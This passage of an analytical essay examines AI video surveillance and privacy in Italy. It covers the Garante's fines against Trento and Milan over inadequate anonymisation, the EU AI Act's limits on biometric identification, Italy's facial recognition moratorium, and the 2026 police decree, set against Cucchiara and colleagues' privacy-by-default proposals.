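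### Trento and Milan

Two Italian cities have tested claims of anonymisation in practice. One was Trento, which joined the local research institute FBK in MARVEL, an EU-funded project much like the surveillance that Cucchiara and colleagues describe. In *L'intelligenza artificiale a servizio della sicurezza urbana* (2023), FBK promised "anonymised" video and audio from five squares, which software would search for signs of danger, from drug dealing to vandalism. The Comune di Trento said on its project page that the system was meant to send real-time alerts to the local police. The video came from the city's existing security cameras and the audio from specially installed microphones, according to ANCE's *Garante; NO all'intelligenza artificiale che viola la privacy* (2024).

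On 11 January 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the city of Trento €50,000 and ordered it to stop the processing. A council question published by the Comune di Trento (2025) summarises the decision. The Garante found that the anonymisation techniques were insufficient and left a risk of re-identification, and that the city had no suitable legal basis for using the data and had breached the principles of lawfulness, fairness and transparency. The fine also covered a second project, Protector, which concerned places of worship. Statewatch's *Trento council fined for illegal AI video and audio surveillance projects* explains that a third project was not penalised because it had not yet processed any data.

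The Trento case shows that a city and a research institute could wrongly call their data anonymous. Better anonymisation alone might not have saved the project, since a city also needs legal authority to collect the original recordings. But the case doesn't show that the Garante would reject every system of this kind.

A more informative case about blurring itself comes from Milan, where the city's mobility agency, AMAT, used two cameras and AI to count pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), AMAT recorded some of the video to check and refine the system, blurred faces and number plates within 15 to 20 minutes, and deleted the source. It kept selected blurred clips for as long as the project lasted. AMAT argued that it was practically impossible for anyone to identify a person with certainty. The Garante nonetheless decided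 that AMAT had not effectively anonymised the data, and fined it €9,000 for this and other violations, according to DLA Piper's *Personal data anonymization and the risk of the DPO being an executor* (2025).

AMAT also argued that covering pedestrians completely would have made it impossible to train the system, because a person's silhouette distinguishes a human from an animal or an object. Cucchiara's research gives some reason to doubt that. Her group trained networks to recognise actions from blurred bodies, and used MOTSynth to train good pedestrian detectors without filming any pedestrians. But MOTSynth has no labels for bicycles or scooters, and AMAT also needed real clips from each junction to compare the software's count with a human one. AMAT could have avoided some of its recordings, but probably not all.

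Hiding a face may not be enough to prevent identification under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of European data protection authorities. The draft defines a person as identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others, by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and can then treat them differently. A guard who stops "the woman in the red coat" has distinguished her and treated her differently without knowing her name. The definition is therefore much broader than the idea of identity in Cucchiara and colleagues' argument.

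Under the three tests the draft proposes, data is anonymous if no one can isolate one person's record, link it with other data, or infer something about that person. If any of these is possible, the data needs closer analysis. The answer can also differ between organisations. A laboratory that receives only well-blurred clips and cannot get the originals may hold anonymous data while the camera operator does not.

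### After the alarm

Chen, Biglari-Abhari and Wang (2017), in *Trusting the Computer*, also argued that people who view footage are a significant cause of unintended privacy breaches and that automation can reduce these breaches. Cucchiara and her colleagues propose that people step in only when there is danger, and only for "those individuals that could be considered to have dangerous behavior".

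The number of people this exposes depends on how often the software raises false alarms. Suppose 50,000 people pass through a station in a day and five are dangerous. Software that detects four of the five, and wrongly flags one harmless person in a thousand, will flag about 54 people, 50 of them harmless. The article contains no test of how often such alarms are wrong.

Cucchiara and colleagues also do not say who decides what counts as dangerous. Whoever chooses and labels the software's training examples may mark a loud group of teenagers or a man sleeping on a bench as a threat. If those labels are biased, the software will repeatedly send guards to the same kinds of people, even without identifying anyone. Blurring does not correct this, because the bias is in how behaviour is judged.

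To identify people after an alarm, the operator also needs footage that shows who they are. If the operator has irreversibly blurred everything, a guard who responds too late can't identify anyone from the recording. The operator therefore has to keep clear footage for a while or use a reversible filter, which *Sanitization of Multimedia Content* describes as well suited to video surveillance for that reason. Either way, the operator can still identify people, including the great majority who never set off an alarm. Their privacy depends on who controls the clear footage or the key, and on how soon the operator deletes them.

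## EU and Italian limits on biometric identification, and where her position falls

The AI Act sets the EU's main limits on when a camera operator may identify people by their faces or bodies. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, and the Act allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses under conditions such as human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy tests.

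### What Article 5 bans

The best-known ban concerns real-time remote biometric identification by police in places open to the public. An example would be a station camera that compares every passing face with a watch list while the passengers are still there. The Act makes three exceptions:

- searching for missing people, or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack, or a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety
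- finding or identifying the suspect in a serious crime, from a list that includes murder and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

None of these applies unless a member state passes a law allowing it, and a state may allow only some of them or none. Police must get authorisation for each use from a judicial or independent administrative authority, and must assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand. In an emergency they can start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours.

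This ban covers only law enforcement. A supermarket that wants to recognise its customers is mainly subject to the GDPR, which restricts the use of biometric data.

The Act also bans building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras. QMUL-SurvFace looks rather similar to such a database, since its faces come from 17 surveillance datasets, but academic collections of this kind probably fall outside the Act because it exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

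Two more bans concern what software infers about people. Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The first ban does not cover age or sex, so the Modena project that sorts people by them would not be banned. Software that estimated students' prejudices from their gestures might also fall outside the second ban, since a prejudice is not an emotion.

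The Act's treatment of person re-identification is less clear. Federica Paolucci, a constitutional law researcher at Bocconi University, told a parliamentary committee in July 2026 that the Act's definition covers any automated biometric identifier, including voice and gait. Paolucci (2026), in *Osservazioni sullo schema di decreto legislativo*, contrasted this with Italian rules that mention only the face. Clothing is not a bodily feature, so a system that matched people only by its colours would probably not count as biometric, though one that also used body shape or gait might. Modern networks learn their own mixture of such features, and an operator may not know which produced a match.

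### Why police may search recordings

Police can also run facial recognition on footage that is hours or days old. The Act classes this as high-risk and allows it. It treats live identification more severely because, according to its preamble, live identification can make much of the population feel constantly watched, can deter people from demonstrating, and leaves little time to check a result before officers act on it. With a recording, police can start from a particular crime and check a match before they approach anyone. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to ban most searches of recordings too, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the member states.

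The argument about checking results is good, but the one about demonstrations is weaker, because a protester has nearly as much to fear from a search the next morning. Paolucci cited *Glukhin v. Russia*, a 2023 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Russian police had used facial recognition to identify a protester from videos posted online, then used it live to find and arrest him. The court found that both uses violated his right to a private life.

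Article 26(10) of the Act requires biometric identification from recordings to be linked to a specific crime. Police looking for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative one whose decisions a court can review. The only exception is the initial identification of a possible suspect, based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

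Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, however. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the "digital omnibus", postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. According to *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), a legal briefing by the company noze, the new date for standalone systems is 2 December 2027. In *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, Padella (2026) criticised the delay for weakening the Act just as Italy was writing its own police rules.

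| Use | Under the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public | Banned, with three exceptions | In force since February 2025 |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | Banned | In force since February 2025 |
| Biometric sorting by race, religion, politics and similar traits | Banned | In force since February 2025 |
| Emotion recognition at work and school | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | In force since February 2025 |
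| Emotion recognition elsewhere | High-risk | Main duties postponed to December 2027 |
| Identification from recordings | High-risk | Main duties postponed to December 2027 |

During the delay, police who search recordings are still subject to data protection law and to any national limits.

### The Act in the 2024 article

Cucchiara and colleagues published their article shortly before the EU adopted the Act. They summed up its effect on surveillance in one sentence, saying that it "prohibits the use of remote surveillance for actions against democracy". Elsewhere they described it as regulating high-risk applications and requiring human oversight, transparency and accountability.

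The sentence is wrong about what triggers the ban. The Act's ban applies when police identify people live, in public, by their bodily features, whether or not they are acting against democracy. A democratic government with good intentions is therefore subject to it, while an authoritarian one could watch a demonstration through cameras that identify nobody without breaching it. The sentence also leaves out searches of recordings and the exceptions to the ban, which were already in the 2021 proposal.

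A more accurate summary of the Act would have helped their case. The Act restricts identifying people much more tightly than watching them, which is close to the distinction they wanted to draw. Software that detects a fall on a platform doesn't compare anyone with a database, so the ban on live identification does not apply to it. Data protection law still does, and the Garante fined the city of Trento for breaking it.

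Cucchiara and colleagues mostly reported other people's concerns about facial recognition. They wrote that its use during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 had raised worries about filming in public places, and that IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling such software to government authorities after a backlash. They criticized governments and companies more bluntly, writing that the United States "dealt a severe blow" to its citizens' freedoms after September 11 and that American and Asian corporations now exercise "a very large control" through social data. They hoped that future AI would be designed for human well-being, which for them includes safety and privacy.

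They said much less about bias. They named fairness as one aim for models that describe images, but did not discuss whether facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than others. Such errors matter under their own proposal because a guard who identifies someone after an alarm may identify the wrong person.

### Italy's moratorium

Italy had its own limits before the AI Act. In December 2021 parliament suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition in public places until it passed a comprehensive law or until the end of 2023. It later extended the suspension to the end of 2025, and in early 2026 extended it again to 31 December 2027, on a proposal by the opposition deputy Riccardo Magi. According to Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of digital rights groups that had campaigned for the extension, the owner of a cinema or a supermarket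 may not install such a system, but police may if the Garante approves. It says judicial authorities don't need that approval for judicial work such as criminal investigations.

The moratorium therefore restricts private companies more than the state. But in practice the Garante had blocked every attempt to install facial recognition in Italian cities, according to Il Post's *Come funzionerebbe il riconoscimento facciale che vuole il governo* (2026).

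For live identification, the EU ban matters more. Italy had no national law to activate the ban's exceptions, so the coalition argued in March 2026 that not even the police should have been using live identification. It is hard to check whether they were, because the coalition said officials had repeatedly cited state secrecy when it asked for information.

### The 2026 police decree

In Law 132 of September 2025, parliament gave the government the job of writing rules for police AI. The cabinet approved a first draft on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament two weeks later. The full text is in the Camera dei deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026).

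Article 8 of the draft covers live identification to prevent serious threats and to find missing people or victims. A senior police officer applies to the public prosecutor and names the purpose, the area, the people sought, the database and the technology. An authorisation lasts for one event or for up to 15 days. The prosecutor can renew it for 15 days at a time while the need remains, and the draft sets no limit on the number of renewals. In an emergency, police can start after telling the prosecutor, then have 24 hours to apply. The prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide, so the software could run for two days before anyone outside the police had approved it. If the prosecutor refuses, the police have to stop and delete the data.

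A separate article covers live searches for suspects and fugitives in criminal cases. There the prosecutor has to ask a judge.

Article 10 covers recordings and caused most of the argument. It allows operators to add facial recognition to existing security cameras, but only for use after a crime or an attempted crime, and only to identify people the police already suspect. However, the June draft also provided for the system to process the face of everyone entering places and events with public order needs. It would store the biometric data locally for seven days, along with the names and seat numbers from scanned tickets.

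Suppose 40,000 people attend a football match and one throws a flare. The system already holds 40,000 numerical descriptions of faces, most with a name and a seat. An officer takes the suspect's face from the video, and the software ranks the spectators by similarity. If it wrongly matches one innocent face in 10,000, the officer will get about four innocent candidates, plus the right one if the software finds him. The draft prohibits decisions with adverse legal effects that rest only on such a match, so the officer would need other evidence.

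The government argued that collecting the data and recognising people are separate steps, and that recognition would follow only after a crime. That fairly describes when officers would see a name, but the software would have analysed every face in the stadium before anyone committed an offence, and everyone's name would already be in the database.

The draft also allows police to work with universities on AI for policing, provided that the contracts bar partners from receiving sensitive operational data and from reusing police-trained systems for commercial or other outside purposes. A laboratory like AImageLab would be bound by these terms if it took part. They are much stricter than the terms on which anyone could download DukeMTMC.

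### Objections, and the version of August

Paolucci mainly criticised Article 10 for requiring no outside authorisation. An officer would decide alone to search the recordings, whereas live identification always involved a prosecutor or a judge. The draft borrowed the AI Act's exception for the first identification of a suspect, but dropped the condition that the facts be directly linked to the offence, and applied the exception to every search. It also allowed searches for any crime, however minor, whereas Italian police can tap a phone only for certain crimes. Paolucci recommended restricting searches by a list of offences or a minimum sentence, and requiring a judge's authorisation.

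She also objected that the draft did not define how much time has to pass before a search stops being "real-time". For example, officers might search stadium footage five minutes after it was recorded, while the crowd is still in its seats. They would need authorisation only if the search counted as "real-time". The AI Act's preamble counts searches made after a short delay as "real-time", to stop users from evading the rules by waiting briefly. Paolucci warned that the draft would let a system's users choose which safeguards applied to them.

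*Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), another submission to parliament, called for Article 10 to be deleted entirely. It also discussed an annual report to parliament on how police use the technology, and removing drug trafficking from the list of crimes that justify live identification.

The Garante supported the draft with conditions. In an opinion of 14 July, it said that indiscriminate biometric processing of everyone at a venue did not seem compatible with Article 26(10), which permits targeted searches for suspects and convicted people. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reports that the EU also issued a warning.

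The cabinet gave final approval to an amended decree on 4 August. ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026) describes the decree as Italy's first comprehensive regulation of police AI. According to noze, which relied on press reports, cameras would now collect images without biometric processing in advance. Recognition would start only after a confirmed offence, and the images would be deleted after seven days unless they were needed for an investigation. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) also reported seven-day deletion and no permanent biometric archives.

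Who would authorise searches was less settled. According to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), the deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said that prosecutors and judges would share the oversight but did not explain how. Prosecutors kept the power to authorise preventive live searches. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so this may satisfy the AI Act's wording. Critics object that a prosecutor represents one side in a criminal case, and that Italian law requires a judge to authorise other intrusive measures.

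The cabinet has approved the decree, but it must also be published in the official gazette before it takes effect. It had not been published by September, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, and it is unclear whether it has been since. One reported reason for the delay was a clause requiring police to delete data they collect without proper authorisation, except for anything "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The Garante had asked the government to define those exceptions in law, but the approved text only refers to an existing decree on police data. Until the new decree takes effect, the EU ban on live identification applies in Italy without exceptions.

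### Her rule applied to the decree

Cucchiara and colleagues wrote two years before the decree, so this comparison is an inference from their principles, not her stated opinion. Article 10 resembles their rule that identification may only follow an alarm, since under Article 10 identification comes after the crime.

Article 10 sets a stricter condition for identification than their rule does. In the earlier station example, their rule could expose all 54 flagged people to identification, including the 50 harmless ones. Under Article 10, police could identify only those they already suspected of a crime on other evidence. But recognition then comes too late to prevent anything, whereas an alarm might bring help in time.

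The June draft fits badly with what they say about everyone else. They wanted privacy by default, meaning that a system protects people without anyone having to switch the protection on. In the stadium, the default would have been a searchable list of faces and names, with a legal rule against searching it until a crime occurred. The rule is a real safeguard, but it depends entirely on the people with access to the list.

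The version reported in August is closer to their position. They accepted that an operator might keep raw footage for authorised staff, so they could hardly object to keeping seven days of clear video. But software can quickly turn a stored image into a searchable description of a face. Without advance processing, someone has to take an extra step, and preferably leave a record of it, but people in the footage are just as identifiable as before. A design nearer to their principles would analyse behaviour first and keep clear images only from the minutes around an alarm. It would keep no clear images of a crime that the software missed and somebody reported the next day, which is presumably why police want the whole week.

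Live searches under Article 8 are furthest from their model. To find one missing child in a station, the software has to compare every passing face with the child's, so it processes the crowd's biometric data before anything suspicious happens on camera. The report of the missing child could count as an alarm that justifies identifying the child, but under their rule the other passengers have done nothing to lose their privacy.

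Their experiments offer no substitute for identification here. A network that recognises actions in blurred video can detect a child crying on platform 3, but it can't identify the child as the one the police are looking for. Their claim that surveillance does not need identity holds for tasks such as detecting falls and fights, but the exceptions in Article 5 are for searches in which the police need to establish identity.
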